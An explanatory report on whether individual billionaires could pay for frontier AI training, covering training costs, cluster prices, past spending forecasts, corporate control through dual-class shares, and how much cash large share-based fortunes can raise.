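# Private billionaire funding of large AI projects: who could pay for frontier training, and why they might

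## What private funding of AI means and why the question arises

Private billionaire funding of artificial intelligence (AI) means that one very rich person, here called a patron, pays for an AI project, either from a personal fortune or through a company that the person controls. The projects considered here are the largest ones, which produce models about as capable as the best of their time. Big technology companies, and AI developers funded by them and other investors, pay for most of that work. A patron's ability to pay depends on what the work costs and how much of the fortune can be spent. It is harder to say whether a patron would choose to pay, because that depends on why anyone would risk so much money on a judgement that other investors may not share.

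### What training a model involves

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a program uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights are useless at first, but an algorithm adjusts them after each batch of examples to reduce the program's errors slightly. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model goes through billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers.

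A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights, and a frontier training run produces a model that ranks with the best of its time. Compute is the processing that chips do, measured in operations or chip-hours. People in the field also use the word for the chips themselves.

Frontier training needs so many chips because a single chip would take far too long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, estimates that the training run behind Grok 4, a 2025 model from the company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The GPU that Epoch uses in its cost calculations has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, but no run keeps its chips at peak. At 40 per cent of peak speed (an illustrative figure), one GPU would need about 40,000 years to do the work of Grok 4's run, and 100,000 GPUs would need a little under five months.

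A patron has to find most of the money for a frontier model at once, because buying a tenth of the chips and training for four years is a poor substitute. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and a training run keeps the chips and methods it began with. Every extra month of training then means starting a month earlier, with worse tools. If tools improve at a steady rate g, a run of length T achieves work in proportion to T × e^(−gT), which is greatest at T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress (improvement in methods that lets the same result be reached with less compute) is a factor of 3 a year, and that computation per dollar of hardware grows by a factor of 1.35 a year. Then g is the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35, about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 of a year, or 8.6 months. Epoch's range is about 6 to 14 months.

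The chips also have to work in step. Usually each one processes its share of a batch, then they all pool their results before any moves on, so one failure stops them all. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, estimate in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs suffers a failure every 18 minutes and needs up to 10 minutes to restart. That leaves 8 minutes in every 18 for training, or 44 per cent. Their method splits the cluster into groups so that only the group with the fault drops out, which raises the share to 80 per cent. Distance also adds delay, which in their network is 30 times as long between GPUs in different buildings as within a rack. So a patron who wants compute needs, as well as the chips, a working installation and engineers who can keep it running.

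Some projects are trying to get round this. *Agora* (2026), a project for training models over the internet, aims to do so without assuming fast links of a known layout, matching chips, or a stable pool of hardware under one operator. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* already credits decentralised methods with reducing many projects' dependence on large central installations. If such methods worked for frontier training, they would widen the choice of hardware, but somebody would still have to pay for the computation.

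### How cost became the barrier

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016. They concluded that, if the trend held, only the best-funded organisations would be able to train frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). This sum is much larger because it covers a year of research, training and service to around a billion users. A private funder might face either cost, depending on whether the aim is to build one model or a lasting competitor to companies like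 OpenAI.

The barrier is higher than the totals suggest because developers must spend the money before anyone knows what the model will be worth, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out. Leading firms can cover this spending with revenue. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop in which compute yields better models, better models attract customers, and their payments finance the next round of compute. A newcomer has no such revenue and must get the money from outside.

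This barrier applies only to the frontier, though. By 2026 a developer could reproduce a 2023 model for less than $10 million, while the original training had cost tens of millions, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Many rich people could pay for an older model, but far fewer funders could pay to match the best. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), current cost trends rule out almost everyone except Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, the AI companies in partnership with them, and their Chinese equivalents. No individual is on that list, but one person controls Meta, which makes it less clear what counts as a billionaire "funding AI".

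### Three arrangements that look alike

A rich person can spend their own cash on a project, direct a company they control to spend its cash, or invest alongside others. News of a billionaire's AI project may refer to any of these.

Suppose a $10 billion project fails completely. A person who paid for all of it in cash would lose $10 billion and would have needed nobody's consent. If a company controlled by the same person paid instead, and that person owned 12 per cent of the shares, they would bear $1.2 billion of the loss and the other shareholders would bear $8.8 billion. The decision would still have been one person's. If the person put $1.2 billion into a joint venture, they would again lose $1.2 billion, but the project could not have started until other investors agreed to supply the remaining $8.8 billion.

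The size of a billionaire's personal stake is a poor guide to who is behind a project. It is more useful to ask who could have refused to fund it. A co-investor acts as a patron only for their own share of the funding, and the rest of the project has to pass the tests that ordinary investors apply.

### What a fortune consists of

Net worth is the value of everything a person owns, minus debts. For the richest people it is mostly the market value of their shares, which is the number they hold multiplied by the current price. Gulf News' *Top 10 billionaires control $2.9 trillion* says this of the ten largest fortunes, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Wealth of Billionaires* adds that the shares are often in a single company that the billionaire runs. Publicly traded shares are simple to value, but the value of a stake in a private company has to be estimated.

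Such wealth can grow and shrink without its owner receiving any money. Forbes put Elon Musk's net worth at $839 billion in March 2026, half a trillion dollars more than a year earlier, and attributed the rise to the value of Tesla and SpaceX. In September 2025 a jump in Oracle's share price added $101 billion to co-founder Larry Ellison's net worth, and Fortune reported a $34 billion drop in his wealth days later.

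These fortunes also produce little cash while their owners hold on to them. In *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*, Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025) matched the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans to tax returns. The private corporations these people owned that pay their own income tax distributed less than 10 per cent of their profits as dividends. For roughly the top 100, taxable personal income was a third of economic income, which includes their share of profits kept in their companies. To pay for something very large, an owner generally has to sell shares, borrow against them, or have the company pay. The relevant measure is therefore spendable wealth, the cash a person can raise within a set time after allowing for tax, falls in the share price and limits on borrowing. For a fortune made of shares, it is smaller than net worth.

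Even so, the wealth of the top 400 rose from the equivalent of 2 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP) in 1982 to 20 per cent in 2025, according to the same study. Both AI costs and the fortunes that might cover them have risen steeply.

### Control without most of the money

Shares carry votes as well as value. In the Council of Institutional Investors' podcast episode *Controllers Unbound with Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel*, the two law professors define a controlling shareholder as one with enough votes to decide director elections and other shareholder votes. Where every share has one vote, 51 per cent guarantees control, and about 30 per cent is enough in practice. Delaware, where most controlled US public companies are incorporated, adopted its own legal definition of control in 2025, which requires one-third of the votes or a contractual right to appoint most of the board,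 according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025).

Dual-class shares let a person control a company while owning a small fraction of its equity, because the class that insiders hold carries extra votes. In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019) give the example of a company with 1,000 shares. The founder holds 91 shares with ten votes each, and the public holds 909 shares with one vote each. The founder can therefore outvote everyone else by 910 to 909 with 9.1 per cent of the equity. In general, if the founder's shares carry r votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs just over 1/(1 + r) of the equity. With twenty votes a share, that is less than 5 per cent. If the public's shares carry no votes, there is no minimum.

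These arrangements are not unusual. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta with about 12 per cent of its equity, according to the Council of Institutional Investors episode. Fortune (2026) reported, from SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, that special shares gave Musk 85 per cent of the company's votes.

### The puzzle

Ordinary investors want an expected return that makes up for the risk. If they think a project's likely payoff will not cover its cost, they will not fund it, and a developer who disagrees has to persuade them or give up. A patron who expects AI to advance much faster than the market expects can act on that belief without persuading anyone, at a scale that would normally require many people to agree.

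Legal scholars have long debated a broader version of this question. Goshen and Hamdani, in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, hold that founders value control because it lets them pursue a plan they believe will beat the market, even after investors begin to doubt it. If the plan works, all shareholders gain in proportion to their stakes. Their example is Henry Ford, who broke with the investors controlling his first two car companies and succeeded with a third that he controlled. They concede that this does not prove the founder right; Ford's second company became Cadillac without him and also did well.

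Bebchuk and Kastiel are much less trusting, and their objection matters more for AI because it gets stronger as the controller's stake shrinks. A controller who owns a fraction a of the company bears only that fraction of any loss. If a project gives the controller a private benefit worth B, they gain from going ahead as long as the company loses less than B/a. Suppose someone would give $1 billion of their own money to see a certain AI system built (again an invented figure). If they funded the project alone, they would accept an expected loss of up to $1 billion. If they owned 12 per cent of a company and fully controlled it, they could rationally accept an expected loss of up to $8.3 billion, most of which would fall on other shareholders.

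Both accounts can be true of the same person, and outsiders can't easily tell conviction from vanity. The difference matters a good deal for whether the money is well spent, though it may hardly matter for predicting whether someone will fund a project.

### Why forecasters and regulators should care

Forecasts of AI progress often include an assumption about who pays, sometimes with little discussion. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated how long the growth in the largest AI experiments could last under two spending ceilings. He set the ceiling for a government project at 1 per cent of US GDP and the ceiling for a company at roughly the research budget of Amazon or Google. The trend could continue for five or six more years under the government ceiling and about four under the company ceiling. Carey did not consider an individual funder. Epoch AI also uses investment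 as an input when it projects how many models will pass a given level of compute.

A patron could change such a forecast less than the sums involved might suggest, because costs grow exponentially. On Carey's assumptions, a budget ten times as large kept the trend going for only 1.1 to 1.4 more years. Costs have since risen more slowly, and at the rate of 2.4 times a year that Cottier and colleagues measured, a tenfold increase in the money available lasts about 2.6 years. At that rate, a patron who doubled the largest budget would bring a given level of spending forward by around ten months.

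The effect on who controls the technology could be larger. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* treats the capital needed for training as the most immediate source of concentrated power over AI, and warns that research groups without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about the leading systems. A patron with voting control concentrates power further, since other shareholders cannot outvote the patron on what to build or release. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026), in *Controllers Unbound*, expect Delaware's recent loosening of its legal limits on controllers to make controlled companies more common.

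### Judging a particular case

It makes sense to begin with money and leave motive until later, since a person who cannot raise the cash does not need a reason to spend it. The questions then run in this order:

1. What would the project cost, and how soon would the bills fall due?
2. How much cash could this person raise in that time?
3. Would the money come from the person's own pocket, from a controlled company or from a stake beside other investors, and who else would have to agree?
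4. Why would this person pay if ordinary investors would not?
5. Would the money buy faster progress, or would it go on chips that the project cannot use well? There is also crowding out to consider, where a patron's money changes little because other investors would have paid anyway.
6. Given all of that, how likely is it to happen, and what would be the first visible sign?

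## Working out what the project would cost

A campus of 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip behind many of the leading models of 2024, costs about $5 billion to build. Using it for three months, long enough for a frontier training run of that year, costs about $500 million. Either figure can be called "the cost of training", but a patron who budgets for the smaller one may not find anyone to supply the chips.

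The $500 million is the run's amortised cost, which covers power, upkeep and a share of the machines' purchase price based on how much of their useful life the run uses. After three months the owner still has a campus, which can run experiments or serve customers, but somebody had to raise $5 billion before the run could start. Neither figure includes researchers' pay or the experiments that come before the run, so the development cost must be worked out too.

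### GPT-4 priced three ways

Cottier and colleagues estimated all of these for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Its final training run had an amortised cost of about $40 million, and the hardware used for it cost about $800 million to buy.

Their method starts with the price of a chip, adds its share of the server and networking equipment, and then writes the total down as better chips reach the market. They assumed that hardware keeps about 72 per cent of its value after one year. The charge to a run is then roughly

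value of the hardware when the run starts × length of the run in years × 0.32

For a $5 billion campus and a three-month run, the formula gives $400 million, and electricity makes up some of the remaining $100 million. This is only a rough check, because the formula is for hardware and buildings last longer. We can also compare the total with rental prices. Three months on 100,000 chips is about 219 million chip-hours, so $500 million is about $2.28 per chip-hour. This is within the range of $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu (2026) use for rented chips in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

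On average, AI chips made up 44 per cent of the amortised cost of a training run, the rest of the servers 29 per cent, the network joining them 17 per cent and energy 9 per cent. A patron with cheap electricity would therefore save very little.

To estimate development cost, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the compute of the final run by between 1.2 and 4 to cover experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. They then added staff costs, which involved more guesswork. They counted the contributors each developer listed (284 for GPT-4), assumed that a typical contributor gave a fifth of their working time, and put median pay at $330,000 a year including shares. For the four models they studied, staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of the total and computing hardware 47 to 64 per cent. Hardware for GPT-4 cost about $90 million over its whole development, which implies a total of at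 least $140 million.

GPT-4 cost $40 million, $140 million or more, or $800 million, depending on what is counted. The amortised figure is useful for judging whether a model was worth making. The purchase price matters more to someone deciding whether they can afford to start, and even $800 million is too low because it leaves out the buildings.

### How fast the price of a run is rising

The growth rate of 2.4 times a year comes from 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most compute when it came out. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.0 to 2.9. Pricing training runs at cloud rental rates roughly doubled the estimates but left the growth rate almost unchanged, at 2.5. When Cottier and colleagues left out models trained on Google's in-house chips, whose cost they had to infer because Google does not sell them, growth was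 about 3 times a year. They projected a billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027.

More recent estimates disagree about how fast training costs are rising. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 3.5 times a year. Its other figures fit with this. The compute in frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 1.49 times as much performance each year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year. But Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, tracks the most expensive training run in Epoch's own database and finds that the record cost rose only about tenfold in the 40 months between GPT-4 and July 2026, which is a doubling each year.

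Part of the gap may come from secrecy, since a record can include only runs that outsiders can estimate. Developers have also moved spending out of the final run. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks its whole development probably used more. A growth rate between 2.4 and 3.5 seems a fair working range, though 2 is possible if the record is a better guide than the trend.

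Another way to price a run is to divide its number of operations by the number one chip performs in an hour, then multiply by the hourly rent. Grok 4's run, the largest known to Epoch AI, would take 350 million H100-hours at 40 per cent of peak speed. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, it would cost between $530 million and $1.05 billion. Denain and Wu assume only 15 to 35 per cent of peak speed for the pre-training runs they price, on chips with slower connections. At those speeds, Grok 4's run would cost more.

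### What experiments add

The factor of 1.2 to 4 applies to a few models developed from 2020 to 2023. The multiple is larger for a whole laboratory. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on research and development (R&D) compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
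| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each period of spending to the models released one quarter later, then used a simulation to account for their uncertainty about chip efficiency and rental prices. Nearly all the error is in the final-run estimates. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's training total, and the company's share drops to about 12 per cent without the Hailuo models.

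Based on OpenAI's numbers, a final training run that costs $1 billion implies around $10 billion of spending on R&D compute. The rest of that money goes on small-scale trials, generating training data, basic research and models that are never released.

A patron might not need to pay for all that, because companies behind the frontier can in principle skip experiments by learning from those ahead, and so put more of their compute into final runs. MiniMax's ratio fits this but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. A patron who is content to follow might manage with a multiple of 4 or 5. One trying to lead should budget for 10, and a newcomer might need more, since OpenAI already had experienced researchers.

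### Clusters and data centres

A cluster, or AI supercomputer, is a set of chips at one site that can work together on a training run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 clusters and fits trends to the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened between 2019 and early 2025. Their performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, about half from adding chips and half from better chips, while their hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year. The leader in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and about $7 billion of hardware. If these trends continued, the leading cluster in June 2030 would have two million chips and $200 billion of hardware, and would draw 9 gigawatts of power, about the output of nine nuclear reactors.

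On the same trend, the leader in November 2026 would have about $20 billion of hardware. The actual leader probably has more. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and that the largest sites are approaching a gigawatt. In Epoch AI's database of frontier data centres, computing hardware typically costs $30 billion per gigawatt of server power, and buildings, cooling, land and other items add $14 billion.

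The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Dividing by the improvement in performance per dollar suggests that the cost of the largest site has grown about 2.2-fold a year, a little faster than the rate in Pilz and colleagues. The database's sizes for sites due in 2027 and 2028 are less certain because they are based on construction plans. Meta's Hyperion, for instance, should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

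Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a slightly lower cost for a typical one-gigawatt data centre, $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, based on a model completed in May 2026. To convert the purchase to a yearly cost, Epoch AI uses a capital recovery factor, the yearly payment that would pay off a dollar of equipment, with interest, over its working life. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the facility, because buildings outlast chips. The total is $8.5 billion a year, but it would be $13 billion if the chips became obsolete after three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven.

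Using such a site for three months therefore costs its owner about $2.1 billion. The site itself costs 18 times as much, compared with 10 times for the H100 campus, so the gap between the costs of using and owning a frontier cluster has, if anything, widened.

An estimate based on the cost per chip comes close to the $38 billion. The H100 campus worked out at $50,000 a chip. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar stayed almost flat until the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, took over. That halves the cost to about $25,000 for each H100-equivalent, so 1.5 million of them would cost $37.5 billion. The inputs are too imprecise to expect such a close match, but the match makes an error of several times unlikely.

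### Earlier attempts to find the ceiling

Forecasters have tried to estimate when AI training would become too expensive for anyone to fund. In 2018, Carey did this using only a starting cost, a growth rate and a budget. He took AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as the largest experiment so far and put its cost at about $10 million. The compute used in the largest experiments was doubling every 3.5 months, or rising tenfold in just under a year. Because hardware was also getting cheaper, by a factor of ten every 4 to 12 years, he estimated that costs were rising slightly more slowly, tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

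His ceiling for a government was $200 billion, which matched the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, and his ceiling for a company was $20 billion. At his pace, the cost would rise from $10 million to $200 billion (4.3 tenfold steps) in 4.9 to 6 years, and to $20 billion (3.3 steps) in 3.7 to 4.6 years. His footnotes combine the two growth rates incorrectly, however. The correct time for a tenfold rise is 1.05 to 1.3 years, which shortens both horizons by three to six months. Even a thousandfold drop in the price of compute, beyond the usual trend, would have added only three or four years.

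The same arithmetic applies to an individual. A patron with $50 billion to spend could have kept up for about half a year longer than a company with $20 billion.

If the trend had continued, training costs would have reached the company ceiling of $20 billion by early 2023. GPT-4 came out that March, and its final run cost about a five-hundredth of that. Growth in compute had slowed to a doubling every 5.2 months, so the trend broke, as Carey said it must, but long before costs reached the ceiling. This does not refute him, because he had presented his dates as upper limits, but it does show that such a ceiling is a poor guide to actual spending.

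Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended much the same trend using cloud prices. The trend implied that a model would cost $450 million by the end of 2021. The projected cost passed that of the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023 and that of a year of the Apollo programme, scaled to the modern economy ($450 billion), in October 2024. By June 2026 a single model would have cost more than the entire US GDP. Assuming that compute per dollar doubled every two years delayed that by less than a year. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and that it might already have done so, since GPT-3 in 2020 had used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted.

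They were right about the break, but their expectation that progress would depend more on better algorithms and less on scaling up compute has proved less accurate. Training compute still grew fivefold a year. By May 2026, according to Epoch AI, the industry's capital expenditure, its spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, was approaching $1 trillion a year.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, Biological Anchors, used biological comparisons to estimate when AI might match human abilities. She assumed that the most anyone would spend on a training run would grow from about $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP. That ceiling is similar to Carey's, but at her pace spending would not reach it until about 2040.

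Cotra's $1 billion figure looked high for a while, and in 2022 she became somewhat less confident of it. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her assumptions with those of forecasters in a 2022 tournament on existential risk. The median forecast among the superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events, was $35 million for the most expensive run by 2024. GPT-4 had already passed that in 2023, and Grok 4's run in 2025 comes to between $500 million and $1 billion on rented chips.

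Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, also judges her close on spending. She was badly wrong about algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30 per cent a year when it turned out to be about 200 per cent. She also expected spending to double every two years after 2025, which looks too slow so far, since even the record in Epoch's database has been doubling every year.

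Companies' budgets have also changed. Carey treated a company's research budget as the most it could spend on one experiment, but companies that expect AI to be profitable can spend more than that by borrowing or selling shares. According to Epoch AI, in June 2026 the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash their operations bring in.

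### How long a budget lasts

Carey's method fits in one line. If the largest project costs C today, costs multiply by g each year, and a patron can spend B on one project, then the patron can match the largest project for

years = log(B / C) / log(g)

If a run costs $1 billion today, a $50 billion budget is 50 times that cost. Dividing the natural logarithm of 50, which is 3.91, by the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor gives the number of years until a single run would cost the whole budget. If costs grow 2.4 times a year, the divisor is 0.875 and the result is about 4.5 years. At 3.5 times a year, the divisor is 1.25 and the result is 3.1 years. If costs only double each year, as in Poleg's series, the result is 5.6 years.

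If the patron has to own the cluster, a $50 billion budget keeps pace with rising costs for only about five months. A one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion, so the budget is 1.3 times the current cost, and that cost grows by a factor of 1.9 each year.

| What the patron must pay for | Yearly growth in cost | $50 billion lasts | $200 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $1 billion run | 2.4 times | 4.5 years | 6.1 years |
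| A $1 billion run | 3.5 times | 3.1 years | 4.2 years |
| A $38 billion cluster | 1.9 times | 5 months | 2.6 years |

The budgets here are illustrative. Quadrupling a budget would let it cover frontier training runs for another one to two years. Judging by Hyperion, $50 billion could fall short by January 2028. Scaling the $38 billion up to 3.7 million H100-equivalents, and allowing for cheaper chips by then, gives a cost of about $60 billion for a site of that size.

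The formula assumes that the patron spends the entire budget on one run or one cluster. Someone who also wants a successor model, or several years of experiments, has to use a smaller B. But a cluster's owner can recover some of its cost by selling computing time, as SpaceX does with some of its capacity, or by selling the chips at their value at the time.

### A price list for late 2026

These are rough prices, and the ranges reflect real disagreement over what a patron would have to buy.

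| Purchase | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| A model near the frontier | $0.2 billion to $2 billion |
| A frontier run on rented chips | $1 billion to $5 billion |
| An owned frontier cluster of one gigawatt | $38 billion to $44 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year |
| A full laboratory for three years, at its 2026 size | $120 billion to $150 billion |

The cost estimate for a model near the frontier starts with the $141 million that MiniMax and the $216 million that Z.ai spent on R&D compute. Adding staff costs, at the shares that Cottier and colleagues found, brings the total to roughly $200 million to $420 million a year. The low end of the range assumes that a follower's costs haven't changed since then, because repeating a known result gets cheaper as the frontier advances. The high end assumes that they have risen along with other developers' costs.

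Renting the compute to repeat Grok 4's training run would cost $1 billion at the upper rental price. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and if costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year since then, a run at today's frontier would cost over $4 billion. Renting a one-gigawatt site for three months would cost a similar amount, since the owner's cost is $2.1 billion and cloud prices have tended to be about double that. These figures cover only the compute for the final run, so a patron starting without a research team would also have to pay for experiments and staff. The patron would also have to find a provider with that much capacity free at once.

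The cluster price covers only the site and its equipment, and assumes grid power. A patron who also builds a power station would pay more. Building at this scale takes about two years, so the cluster would no longer be the largest by the time it opened.

The laboratory is the hardest to price because the leading ones are growing so fast. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of a little under $40 billion, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's commitment for 2026 is about $50 billion. Three years at those rates gives the range in the table, but much of that compute serves customers. Epoch AI describes OpenAI's 2026 commitment as roughly triple its 2025 compute budget, which puts the 2025 budget near $17 billion. It had projected $9 billion of R&D compute for that year, or about half the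 budget. If that share still holds, a patron funding only research would need $60 billion to $75 billion over three years.

That figure assumes spending stays flat. Compute spending has been tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. A patron who spent $40 billion on compute in the first year and tripled that spending in each of the next two would pay $520 billion in total. Staff would cost extra, but the public figures do not show how much; Epoch AI could not separate pay from Anthropic's other expenses.

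## How much cash a fortune yields, and who has enough

A full laboratory costs up to $150 billion for three years. The Bloomberg Billionaires Index put Elon Musk's fortune at more than five times that, $813 billion, on 25 November 2026, according to International Business Times' *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026). Most of that fortune is in shares, though, and chip makers want cash. An owner who sells shares owes tax, gives up votes and tends to push the price down. Borrowing against the shares avoids the tax, but the loan can come due at a bad time.

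### Selling shares

A founder who got shares when the company was worth almost nothing owes tax on nearly the whole sale price. The top US federal rate on shares held for over a year is 23.8 per cent (20 per cent capital gains tax plus a 3.8 per cent tax on investment income), so a $10 billion sale leaves $7.6 billion. California's tax of up to 13.3 per cent would reduce that to $6.3 billion. Texas and Florida don't tax the gain, so moving there can be worthwhile. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, left Washington State for Florida in late 2023, after Washington introduced a 7 per cent tax on large gains. He sold $8.5 billion of Amazon shares the following February, and the move saved him about $600 million in tax.

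A patron who gives shares to a charity pays no tax on the gain, and the charity can sell them almost tax-free. A non-profit laboratory could therefore get about 30 per cent more from the same shares than a laboratory that the patron funds by selling them and paying the tax.

The effect on the share price is harder to predict. Traders use a rule of thumb called the square-root law:

fall in price ≈ typical daily price move × √(shares sold / shares traded in a day)

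Tóth and colleagues (2011), in *Anomalous Price Impact and the Critical Nature of Liquidity in Financial Markets*, found that the square-root law fitted a large set of orders from one trading firm. Bezos's sale of 50 million Amazon shares over nine trading days in February 2024 is a rough check. About that many shares change hands on one ordinary day, and the price typically moves by about 2 per cent a day, so the law implies a fall of 2 per cent. The price went from $169 to $167. Ordinary market noise over nine days could easily produce that change, so this is weak evidence for the law, but the sale clearly did not lower the price much. For a sale four times as large, the law implies a fall of about 4 per cent.

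The rule leaves out what buyers infer from the seller's identity. In *The Market for Securities* (1972), Scholes studied sales of large blocks of shares and found that the size of the block made little difference to the price. Prices fell most when the sellers were companies or their officers, who might know something buyers didn't. Lakonishok and Lee (2001), in *Are Insider Trades Informative?*, found that insiders' purchases predicted later returns but their sales hardly did. Insiders have many reasons to sell, so a founder who sells on a published schedule tells buyers little. Surprises lower the price more. In November 2021 Musk asked Twitter users whether he should sell a tenth of his Tesla shares, and the price fell 16 per cent in two trading days.

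American rules also slow a founder down. Officers and directors must report each trade within two business days. If they want the legal protection of a pre-arranged selling plan, they must wait at least 90 days after adopting it before selling under it. Unless the company registers a special offering, their sales in any three months can't exceed 1 per cent of the company's shares or an average week's trading, whichever is greater. In a company worth $1.5 trillion, 1 per cent is $15 billion. Founders of newly listed companies are usually also bound by a lock-up agreement not to sell for some months.

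Selling shares also means giving up votes. Founders who own two classes of shares can sell the low-vote shares first, but once those run out, each further sale weakens their control of the company.

### Borrowing and dividends

A margin loan is a loan secured on shares, and its size relative to those shares is the loan-to-value ratio. If the shares fall far enough for the ratio to reach an agreed trigger, the lender makes a margin call, and the borrower must repay part of the loan or pledge more shares. Otherwise the lender can sell the shares. The fall that sets this off is

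1 − (starting ratio / trigger ratio)

If a loan starts at 20 per cent of the value of the shares pledged against it, and a margin call comes at 35 per cent (an illustrative figure), a 43 per cent fall in the share price triggers the call. Tesla lost 65 per cent of its value in 2022. With the same trigger, a borrower would have had to start at about 12 per cent to avoid a margin call.

Companies restrict this kind of borrowing because a forced sale hurts all their shareholders. By 2023 Tesla had capped Musk's borrowing against its shares at $3.5 billion, or 25 per cent of the value of the pledged shares if that was lower. Larry Ellison has had more freedom at Oracle, and by 2025 had pledged about 30 per cent of his shares. A billionaire can also sometimes offer a guarantee instead of cash, as Ellison did in December 2025 when he personally guaranteed $40.4 billion of the financing for Paramount's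 bid for Warner Bros. Discovery.

Borrowing triggers no tax, which is much of its appeal. But the patron eventually has to repay the loan, usually by selling shares, so borrowing mostly just provides cash sooner.

Dividends are steadier and much smaller. Ellison's Oracle shares pay him a little over $2 billion a year, and Steve Ballmer, the former chief executive of Microsoft, gets about $1 billion a year from his Microsoft shares. Amazon and Tesla pay no dividends. Dividends from the largest technology fortunes might cover a follower's model or the interest on a loan, but not a cluster.

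### A formula for spendable wealth

Spendable wealth over a set period is roughly

C + Vq(1 − d)(1 − t) + V(1 − q)(1 − d)pL − R

C is cash in hand plus dividends, and V is the market value of the person's shares. The second term is the proceeds of selling a fraction q of the shares when the price falls by d and the tax rate is t. The third term is the amount the owner could borrow by pledging a fraction p of the remaining shares at a loan-to-value ratio L. R is money already committed, including earlier loans secured on the same shares.

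In a standard one-year case, an American founder sells 10 per cent of the shares, the price falls by 10 per cent, and tax takes 23.8 per cent of the proceeds. The founder pledges 30 per cent of the remaining shares, as Ellison has, and borrows 20 per cent of their value. This case leaves out C and R. Each $100 billion of shares yields $6.9 billion from sales and $4.9 billion from loans, or $11.7 billion in total after rounding. If the founder sells another tenth of the original stake each year, the total rises to $18.0 billion over two years and $24.4 billion over three.

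After the first year, it rises by less than $7 billion a year because the founder can borrow against each share only once. These assumptions are for someone trying hard to raise cash, and most billionaires have never come close to them.

### Musk and Twitter

Musk agreed to buy Twitter in April 2022 for about $44 billion and lined up $46.5 billion to cover the price and other costs. He was worth about $250 billion at the time, so he would have had $29 billion of spendable wealth in the standard case.

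His first plan came very close to that. Banks would lend $13 billion to Twitter itself and $12.5 billion to Musk, secured on $62.5 billion of his Tesla shares. He would put in the other $21 billion, including about $4 billion of Twitter stock he already owned, so he had to raise $29.5 billion in new money. The match is partly circular, because the loan-to-value ratio in the standard case comes from this loan. Still, it suggests that 12 per cent of a fortune is about the most that lenders and sellers will believe someone can raise in a year.

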